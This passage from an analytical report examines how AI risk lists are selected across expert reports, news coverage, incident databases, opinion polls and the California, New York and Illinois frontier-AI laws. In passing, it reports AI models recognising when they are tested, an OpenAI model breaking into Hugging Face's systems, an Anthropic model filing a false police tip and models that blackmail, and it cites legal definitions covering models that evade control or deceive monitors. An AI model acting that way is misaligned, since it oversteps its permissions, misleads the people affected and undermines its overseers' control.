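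Bengio and colleagues explain the change by the second edition's scope, which is limited to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio argues that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report will complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. If the UN panel takes up the four dropped subjects, people who read both reports will lose nothing, but a minister who reads only Bengio's report will find no assessment of them.

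The rule doesn't fully explain which subjects were kept and which were dropped. Harm from AI-generated media was kept, although Bengio and colleagues say the evidence on it is now robust, and a scammer doesn't need the most advanced model to fake a photograph. Environmental harm was dropped, although developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to push the frontier forward.

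The treatment of risks with no track record is more consistent. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. They therefore accept laboratory studies, modelling and theory as evidence, and say where it is thin. They wrote that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but included the risk because models were getting better at working autonomously and more often recognised when they were being tested. Their evidence stops in December 2025, months before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems.

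On biological weapons, expert panels rely partly on developers' failure to rule out a risk. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to their models because tests had not ruled out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

NIST left speculative risks out of its profile because there was too little evidence for them, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason to include a risk. A harm can therefore drop off their list because researchers already understand it fairly well. So the fact that the 2026 edition of their report omits bias is almost no evidence that the experts think it minor, especially as the 2025 edition covered it. Roytburg and Miller criticised the 2025 edition for "largely neglecting" bias and fairness, but that criticism fits the 2026 edition better.

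### Money, recruitment and seats on the panel

Funders could shape these lists by choosing whom to fund, but neither study of the two fields measured whether they do. Roytburg and Miller partly attribute the divide to separate funding streams and departments. They also say that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, has heavily influenced AI safety, but their data cover only co-authorship. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that private funding and lobbying may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields, but leave the question to others.

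It would be hard to establish whether funders influence which risks researchers list. Researchers who fear catastrophe probably apply to organisations that share the fear, so a list could match its funder's concerns without the funder influencing anyone. Comparing what the same people listed before and after they changed funders would help distinguish influence from self-selection. The same problem affects recruitment, since a laboratory that hires people who already agree with it does not need to tell them what to leave out.

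Panel membership is easier to examine because Bengio and colleagues publish the names. The second edition dropped bias even though its writers included Shalaleh Rismani, who helped write a 2023 taxonomy of the social harms of algorithms, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a co-author of both Weidinger's 2021 list and the study of the two fields. So the omission can't be explained by an absence of writers from the ethics tradition.

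The sponsor may also have influenced the report. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, and the British government removed bias from the institute's focus in February 2025, the month planning for the second edition began. But the second edition also dropped privacy, copyright and the environment while keeping labour markets, and its writers had full discretion over the content.

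Eighteen companies also reviewed a draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Developers might have welcomed the removal of copyright and privacy, since people can sue them over both. But they had as much reason to want the sections on loss of control and biological weapons removed, since those could lead governments to restrict their models, and both sections stayed. Bengio writes that the narrower scope followed "extensive consultation", but doesn't say who asked for the change.

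## News coverage and incident databases

The experts on Bengio's panel had about a year to write and could discuss loss of control while the evidence for it was still thin. Most reporters have a day or two and an editor who wants to know what happened, so news coverage focuses on events that have already occurred. This also affects the databases that researchers and governments use to count AI harms, because they take most of their material from the press.

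### How a risk becomes news

If a hiring program ranks older applicants too low, a rejected 55-year-old gets the same email as every other rejected applicant and can't tell that software made the choice. An applicant who suspects bias has only their own rejection as evidence, which doesn't prove bias. The pattern shows up only in the records of thousands of applicants, which the employer or its vendor holds. A reporter therefore has no event to write about, no victim to name and nobody to quote. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday gave reporters all three, along with a new legal question.

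Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the path from a harm to a database entry as a funnel with six filters:

1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. A database picks up the report.
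6. The report fits the database's definition.

The first four filters largely determine whether a harm becomes news. A harm has to pass all six to reach the database, so small disadvantages multiply. For example, with invented numbers, if one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each filter and another has a 50% chance, about 26% of the first kind and less than 2% of the second reach the database. The first would look about 17 times as common even if the two happened equally often.

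A shocking answer from an American chatbot easily gets into the news and incident databases, because it spreads online and the company has to issue a statement. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

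Statistical harms can still become news if somebody counts them. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) note in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that investigative journalists helped expose problems with COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, and the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. But few newsrooms can spare people for months of work on an investigation that may find nothing.

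The risk of human extinction made news in September 2026 even though there were no victims to interview. Semafor wrote that existential fears "broke containment" after the Anthropic researcher's resignation and a colleague's public estimate of the odds. The singer Sheryl Crow then joined in. The same month, according to Ortutay, Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. In each case, the news was something a person had said or done. Such coverage favours risks that worry people whose words and actions make news, and those of rejected job applicants rarely do.

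### What the coverage contains

Allaham and colleagues measured which AI risks the news covers. They searched an index of online news for 40 AI-related keywords in outlets from six countries, between January 2022 and October 2024. They could retrieve the text of 31,252 articles, and a language model picked out the 12,385 (about 40%) that described at least one negative impact. The model then sorted each impact into one of the MIT taxonomy's seven domains. Its choices agreed well with the researchers' on a sample of 300. The table gives the share of each country's articles that covered four of the domains. An article could count toward more than one domain.

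| Domain | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

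The first row is surprising if slow harms are hard to report as news. Its domain includes unemployment, inequality and environmental damage, which security lists and company filings mostly leave out. Reporters can probably cover these subjects through layoffs, strikes, new studies and forecasts. But the domain also includes competition between developers and weak regulation, so the figure can't show whether the press wrote much about any one subject, such as power concentration.

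The domain on how people use AI, which covers overreliance and loss of autonomy, had the smallest share of articles, at 9.3%. The language model also classified this domain least accurately. A person's gradual loss of independent thinking is hard to report as a news event.

Coverage in American outlets differed by politics. In right-leaning outlets, 43.1% of articles covered misuse and 25.7% covered socioeconomic and environmental risks. In left-leaning outlets, the shares were 36.2% and 36.7%. Articles in the same category may also differ in content. Right-leaning outlets wrote about misuse of AI to push a "leftist agenda", while left-leaning ones wrote about misuse to spread far-right conspiracy theories, and a coder would count both as misuse.

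The sample leans towards free news because paywalls and dead links limited the researchers to 17.5% of the articles they identified. It may also favour subjects already known as AI failures, since nine of the 40 keywords came from articles in the AI Incident Database.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the amount and tone of AI coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) analysed the kinds of situation that sentences about AI describe, and found that danger and risk took up a larger share after the release. Total coverage grew so much that almost any AI-related subject probably got more space, even if its share fell.

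*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) had human coders sort Swedish news articles by their central argument. Articles about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, increased most, while those about long-term risks rose modestly. Most articles had no central argument about risk. The coders' example of a "no risk" article described how AI is changing the labour market and argued that Sweden should invest to avoid falling behind. A newspaper can therefore write a lot about AI and jobs without treating job losses as a risk.

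Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used a language model to infer the moral of each of 12,924 articles published since 2022. They found that North American articles were more cautionary than those from China, India and the Middle East. All the articles were in English, so the Chinese ones probably came mainly from outlets that write for foreign readers, and may differ from what people in China read.

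It is less clear how much reporters rely on companies for these stories. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found more mentions of AI in sentences with quotations and comments after ChatGPT's release, but that increase alone doesn't show whether the people quoted were executives or critics.

### One list in five newsrooms

Coverage of Anthropic's prospectus is an extreme case of reporters relying on a company, because Anthropic wrote the list of risks they chose from. It is also a useful test, since every newsroom got the same 93 pages at the same time. Fortune, Axios, CBS, ABC News (*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026) and Bloomberg (*Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO*, 2026) all published stories within about a day.

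| Story | Risks in the headline | Risks in the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Nolan, Fortune | End of humanity; feud with the Pentagon; Amodei's reputation | Existential risk, after competition, regulation and the economy |
| Mills, Axios | "Extraordinary risks" | Threats to humanity; models that blackmail; $750 billion in computing commitments |
| CBS News | None named | Routine business risks and extraordinary ones from Anthropic's models, with no examples |
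| ABC News | None named | Existential risk |
| Bloomberg | Catastrophic or existential risks | The same, with slowing revenue growth and regulation |

Four of the five outlets put the threat to humanity in the headline or opening, although it takes up very little of the filing. The outlets have different owners, so shared news judgement explains this better than any one owner's interests. The warning was also new, according to Mills, who called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in a filing. An editor could also defend the choice because extinction would be worse than anything else on the list.

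None of the five headlines or openings mentions power concentration or the land, water and electricity that data centres use. Nolan quotes the warning about concentrated power and wealth further down the article, after mentioning cyberattacks. CNBC had already reported in August that the prospectus would call public anger over data centres a key risk, and Gizmodo had picked up the story, so it was no longer new by October.

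Mowshowitz wrote about the filing for readers already familiar with the company. One of his ten takeaways is that Anthropic's core business plan is for its AI to speed up its own improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Developers' safety frameworks already cover the danger of such recursive self-improvement, yet none of the five outlets opened with it, perhaps because it is harder to explain than the end of humanity.

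ABC illustrated its story with a report about an Anthropic model that had submitted a false tip in a Philadelphia homicide investigation. The incident was minor compared with the warning, but it had a date, a place and police officials to quote.

### How databases inherit the selection

An incident database is a public collection of reported cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries into the MIT taxonomy, so its counts are based on the same news reports as that database.

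Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named people had sent 4,932, an average of 40 each. Most of them come across an article and submit it, so the number of articles attached to an incident doesn't measure press interest well. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that one contributor stopped looking for more articles when new ones added nothing, or when they ran out of time.

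The OECD's monitor groups news articles with software and classifies them with language models. It groups articles only within a four-day window, so a court ruling months after an accident can be counted as a second incident. In 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database held 1,460, a gap partly explained by duplicates and general trend stories. The monitor also held 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Quoting the combined total of 14,530 as a count of harms overstates the number by more than 50%.

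The databases also leave out subjects that the press covers. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, so they can include an artist's lawsuit over a copied picture but not a gradual fall in illustrators' earnings. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were among the most reported in Allaham's sample, yet much of that coverage would not meet the databases' definition, so incident counts are a poor guide to which harms the press takes seriously.

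*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found the same problem in 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from three databases. Lawsuits and alarming single events dominate, while growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces an event to report. Every account came from an adult third party, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, rather than a child.

The people who maintain these collections acknowledge these limits. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by a team that includes the database's staff, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and technical detail is unavoidable. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) adds that submitters' and reviewers' views affect what gets in, and recommends regular audits.

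These limits matter most when someone uses the databases to separate "real" harms from speculative ones. An entry is fairly good evidence that something happened, although the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses. A missing entry is much weaker evidence that nothing happened. It would mean something for fatal crashes of driverless cars in the United States, which regulators investigate and reporters follow closely, but it means almost nothing for biased credit scores. Treating a harm as speculative because it has no entry can hurt both research traditions, since it makes slow harms that are already happening look as hypothetical as disasters that have not happened yet.

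Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* counted incidents in the AI Incident Database by the company that had deployed the AI system. Tesla had the most, with 39, while Facebook had 36 and OpenAI had 20. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used a different method, matching 1,901 incidents to companies' annual filings, and linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. OpenAI's products may have become more harmful, but they also have far more users and get far more attention than before.

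*Whose Risks Count?* also looked for incidents involving a type of risk that the responsible company had not disclosed. It can't establish whether such an incident cost the company nothing, in which case securities law probably required no disclosure, or caused a loss that the company kept quiet.

### Correcting the counts

Mengesha and colleagues borrow a remedy from epidemiology by estimating how many people faced a danger as well as how many it harmed. They tried this on conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as a harm if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

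| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The OECD monitor shows a nearly tenfold rise, but almost all of it comes from duplicates and general articles about the problem. The estimates suggest that harmful responses rose by about 70% while the conversations tripled, so the rate of harm fell from roughly 60% to 33% even though many more people were harmed in total. The databases recorded so few cases because hardly anyone reports a bad conversation unless it ends in injury or death.

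The estimates are rough. OpenAI had published the share of users whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning, and how often its models responded badly in "challenging" conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to every chatbot. If ordinary conversations go better than challenging ones, the estimated number of harmful responses is too high in both years. The trend could still hold, because a bias that stays the same largely cancels out when two years are compared, though not if companion apps popular with teenagers had got worse while ChatGPT improved. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers' model gave a 59% chance that the rate of harm was falling as use grew and a 10% chance that both were rising. In the remaining cases there was no clear answer.

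Driverless car crashes are easier to count because American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, even if they get no news coverage. Reported crashes nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the cars drove more than three times as far, so crashes per million miles fell from about nine to between five and six.

The method works badly for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, since attackers don't announce their attempts and targets may never notice the failed ones. The researchers recommend population surveys and company data for harms that are too private or too widespread for individual reports. Much of what outsiders can count would then depend on what companies choose to publish. By May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who discuss suicide with it,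 although Gemini was the second most used chatbot.

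## Effects on public concern

Four of the five newsrooms that covered Anthropic's 93 pages of risks led with the threat to humanity. If coverage like that determines what the public worries about, editors strongly influence which AI risks people want governments to deal with. Their influence is even greater if people can only worry about so much at once, because a reader frightened of extinction might then care less about a biased hiring program.

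### The distraction argument

The idea that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns has prominent supporters. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. The editors also called "narratives about existential risks", meaning risks to human survival, fearmongering. The same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender published a *Scientific American* article whose title urged readers to focus on real harm "over the end-of-humanity hype".

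Others worry more about the effect on officials than on readers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. One of the paper's authors has also accused wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

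*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite claim that worries reinforce one another, and argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. *Attention on existential risk from AI* describes a debate in which some people make the weaker claim that the two concerns can coexist without taking resources from each other.

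*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current harms and questions each premise. Critics say, for instance, that such talk feeds hype and investment, but ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible if people discuss only abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms. A warning that mentions both current and future dangers would be less open to the objection.

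### What five headlines did

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument about individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a platform where people sign up for research studies, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

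Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI's catastrophic risks, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

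Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings. "Clear" means the result held up after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | Not measured | +0.25, clear |
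| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | Not measured | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

The headlines raised people's concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study they also raised concern about immediate harms, which supports the idea that worries reinforce one another. That effect was smaller and uncertain in the third study, so the support is modest. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

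The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. It did not recur in the third, where the published figures imply an effect between roughly −0.2 and +0.4, so any fall was too small to matter much. The second study differed in two ways that might explain its result. Half its participants were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement per category instead of all of them.

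These results count against the claim that reading about extinction makes a person care less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about long-term effects. By 2024 participants had lived through many months of warnings, including a widely reported 2023 statement on extinction signed by AI scientists and chief executives, so they may have learned little from five more headlines. The experiment also only added headlines, whereas a newspaper that runs an extinction story may have no room for one about credit scoring.

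Rating scales also let people rate every risk as very worrying, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose among risks. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in their first two studies, but they based their main test on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that their findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

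### Whether warnings persuade people, and to do what

Longer exposure can have much larger effects, at least on some audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk and discussion about extinction. Their median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds least. But an audience that starts at 50% is unusual. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%, though the question was different. The Harvard study also had no obvious way to distinguish lasting changes of mind from temporary effects of the event.

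AI experts are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) surveyed 111 of them and found only a small, inconclusive rise in concern after they read arguments about AI safety. One expert complained that the reading extrapolated trends too freely.

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the story to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of the researchers work for organisations that run or study public campaigns, so they had a practical interest in learning which messages work, but no obvious interest in finding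 that messages about extinction don't.

A poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026 fits their argument. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both thought it likely and named AI.

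### How the question changes the answer

The share of people who say they fear human extinction depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race.

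| Pollster | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten survival | 73% |
| YouGov | Concerned that some technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

These figures are compatible. People can be concerned about a danger they think unlikely, as those who buy fire insurance are, and it takes very little conviction to agree that something "could potentially" happen. The three polls also took place at different times, and the Quinnipiac interviews followed a burst of publicity about rogue AI agents.

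The answers a survey offers also affect its results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer in June 2026, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Quinnipiac instead asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said harm and 34% said good. The negative share is almost the same in both polls, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's.

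Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for because their results can be very inaccurate. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample. Hoes and Gilardi's participants had also chosen to sign up. They were randomly assigned to groups, so comparisons between the groups are still fair, but the overall level of worry in the study may not match the country's.

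### What the public, experts and companies put first

Pew Research Center asked American adults and AI experts the same questions in 2024. The first two columns show the share who were extremely or very concerned, as reported in Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*. The last column shows how company documents and technical lists treat the same subject.

| Worry | Public | AI experts | Elsewhere |
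|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | 16 of the 100 largest companies acknowledge it; NIST and OWASP list it |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% | NIST mentions emotional attachment to AI |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% | Absent from all 50 annual filings studied, and from the NIST and OWASP lists |
| Bias | 55% | 55% | 41 of the 100 largest companies acknowledge it; NIST lists it |

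Job loss is the clearest case of a risk that the public ranks high and most official and corporate lists leave out. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries.

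The gap between the public and experts depends on which experts a pollster asks. Of the experts Pew surveyed, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI, and 15% were more concerned than excited. The MIT team's Delphi panel of AI risk specialists put inequality and unemployment among the five dangers most likely to become catastrophic even with precautions. On jobs, then, the public may be closer to people who study AI's risks than to the wider AI profession.

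Power concentration is the reverse case. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to pick their top three concerns from the 24 types, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose power concentration and 22.1% chose disinformation and influence. Random picks would have given each type 12.5%. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged power concentration. It is hard to say where the public ranks it. Pew's comparison covered inaccurate information, impersonation, misuse of data, bias, jobs, human connection and people not understanding what AI can do, but not power or extinction.

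People may still care about the subject. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When YouGov had an AI interviewer hold open-ended conversations with Americans, 32% talked about corporate responsibility, including companies' profit motives. Distrusting executives isn't the same as fearing that they will gain lasting control, but these results give pollsters reason to think some people have that fear.

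The lists and the public's concerns can overlap, as they do on privacy. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Privacy is also among the risks that government documents cover most often.

### Headlines and worries over time

The reasons people give for worrying about AI don't closely match press coverage, which suggests that they don't mostly worry about whatever the press covers. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) describes a June 2025 survey that asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to give the main reason in their own words. The most common answer, from 27% of them, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Inaccurate information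 came next (18%), then the difficulty of controlling AI (17%) and crime and other misuse (11%).

Yet overreliance and lost autonomy were the least covered domain in Allaham's study of the news. Many people have probably seen a child use a chatbot for homework, or used one for their own work, so they don't need news coverage to know about the problem. The comparison is rough because the news sample covered six countries and ended in 2024.

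Changes over time are also hard to attribute to headlines. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the share who are more concerned than excited at 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. ChatGPT had only just come out when Pew ran the 2022 survey. People encountered the product and the publicity together over the following months, so their effects on the increase can't be separated. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52%, through three more years of warnings. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life also changed little, from 55% in March 2026 to 53% in September, after the publicity about rogue agents.

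Fear of extinction has risen among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Either the two groups saw different coverage or they reacted differently to the same coverage. An earlier YouGov poll bears on the distraction argument. Compared with March 2025, more Americans feared the end of the human race and slightly more were very concerned about particular effects of AI, but fewer expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. The worries mostly seem to have risen together, though one cause, such as better chatbots, could have raised several of them without any one affecting another.

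Researchers have few long series that could settle the matter, because most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots, as Our World in Data notes. The surveys also depend on their own lists of risks. When Pew named job losses, 56% of Americans said they were highly concerned about them, but job losses are not among the four main reasons that Pew reported from people's own words a year later. The questions differed, and people asked for one main reason will leave out others, but some of the 56% may have expressed concern because Pew raised the subject.

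Prompting can also bring out concerns that people already have but wouldn't think to mention. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 960 Americans named a wide range of risks after seeing concrete situations in which people use AI, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a few. So an omission from a survey answer needs the same caution as one from a company's filing. Someone who never mentions biased lending may not care about it, or may never have had a reason to connect a refused loan with AI.

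## Effects on law, testing and oversight

Many Americans worry that AI will cause job losses, but the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most capable models don't cover job losses. All three do cover help with biological weapons. One likely reason is that developers already listed biological weapons as a risk and had ways to test for that risk.

### From safety frameworks to statutes

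When California's legislators passed SB 53 in September 2025, they could build on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which already covered biological weapons. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, includes a finding that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. The law therefore requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it.

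Those frameworks have to address "catastrophic risk", which has a two-part definition. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
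- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but thought it too broad and unspecific, and amendments in March 2026 aligned it with California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as built on the same "core regulatory template". The table compares the three state laws with the EU's Code of Practice, which the drafters finished in July 2025. The Illinois column relies partly on a version of the bill from before the governor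 signed it.

| | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons entry | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in making or releasing such weapons | Same as California |
| Smallest harm that counts | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Same as California |
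| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test most models | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | Same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Power concentration | An example to consider | Not covered | Not covered |
| Job losses | Not named, though "economic security" is an example to consider | Not covered | Not covered |

In all three states, large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. But the states let each developer set its own thresholds, including the level of biological skill it considers too high for a model.

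The EU Code is more specific about testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text, which says that developers trying to draw out a model's abilities must match the skill of the people who might misuse it. Testers need experience with the particular danger, enough computing power, and access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, since a refusal can hide what a model knows. For most risks, the Code suggests at least 20 business days of testing. Independent evaluators then run their own tests, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and assess it again.

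This work costs both governments and companies money. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state will charge large developers for the office that oversees them. American and British government institutes also test models for biological and chemical dangers.

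It is hard to say how much of this came from the companies' lists. Governments feared biological weapons long before language models existed, so the frameworks and the laws could reflect the same fear. But some borrowing is explicit. California and New York both cite the companies' frameworks as the practice they were making compulsory, and the Code's drafters would include only risks that international frameworks already recognised. Influence also runs the other way, since OpenAI again named manipulation in a governance document after the Code listed it.

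Regulators may never learn of an incident even when it involves a listed danger. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and there are no reports that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems did either. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but OpenAI said it had not been monitoring that model. The break-in therefore probably would not have met the definition.

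### Where job losses and power concentration dropped out

New York's RAISE Act leaves out job losses, although the state's legislators had read a list that included them. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a press release about the Act, quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning of "large-scale labour market impacts, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks", and of society losing control of AI. The Act covers hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. California's findings list the same three dangers in the same order and also omit the labour market.

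The definition of catastrophic risk would exclude job losses even if legislators had wanted to include them. If a bank replaced 5,000 call-centre staff with a chatbot over two years, there would be no single incident and no injuries, and the lost salaries would probably not count as damage to property. The chatbot would also have done none of the three things on the list. New York's law excludes falls in share prices, so a stock-market crash caused by AI would not count either.

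Power concentration received more recognition in Europe. In December 2024, while experts were drafting the Code, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gave it its own category, covering military, economic and political power. The final Code includes "concentration of power" among the examples that developers must draw on when they look for systemic risks beyond the four mandatory ones. Developers can still conclude that the risk isn't systemic, in which case they don't have to test for it, set limits or bring in outside evaluators.

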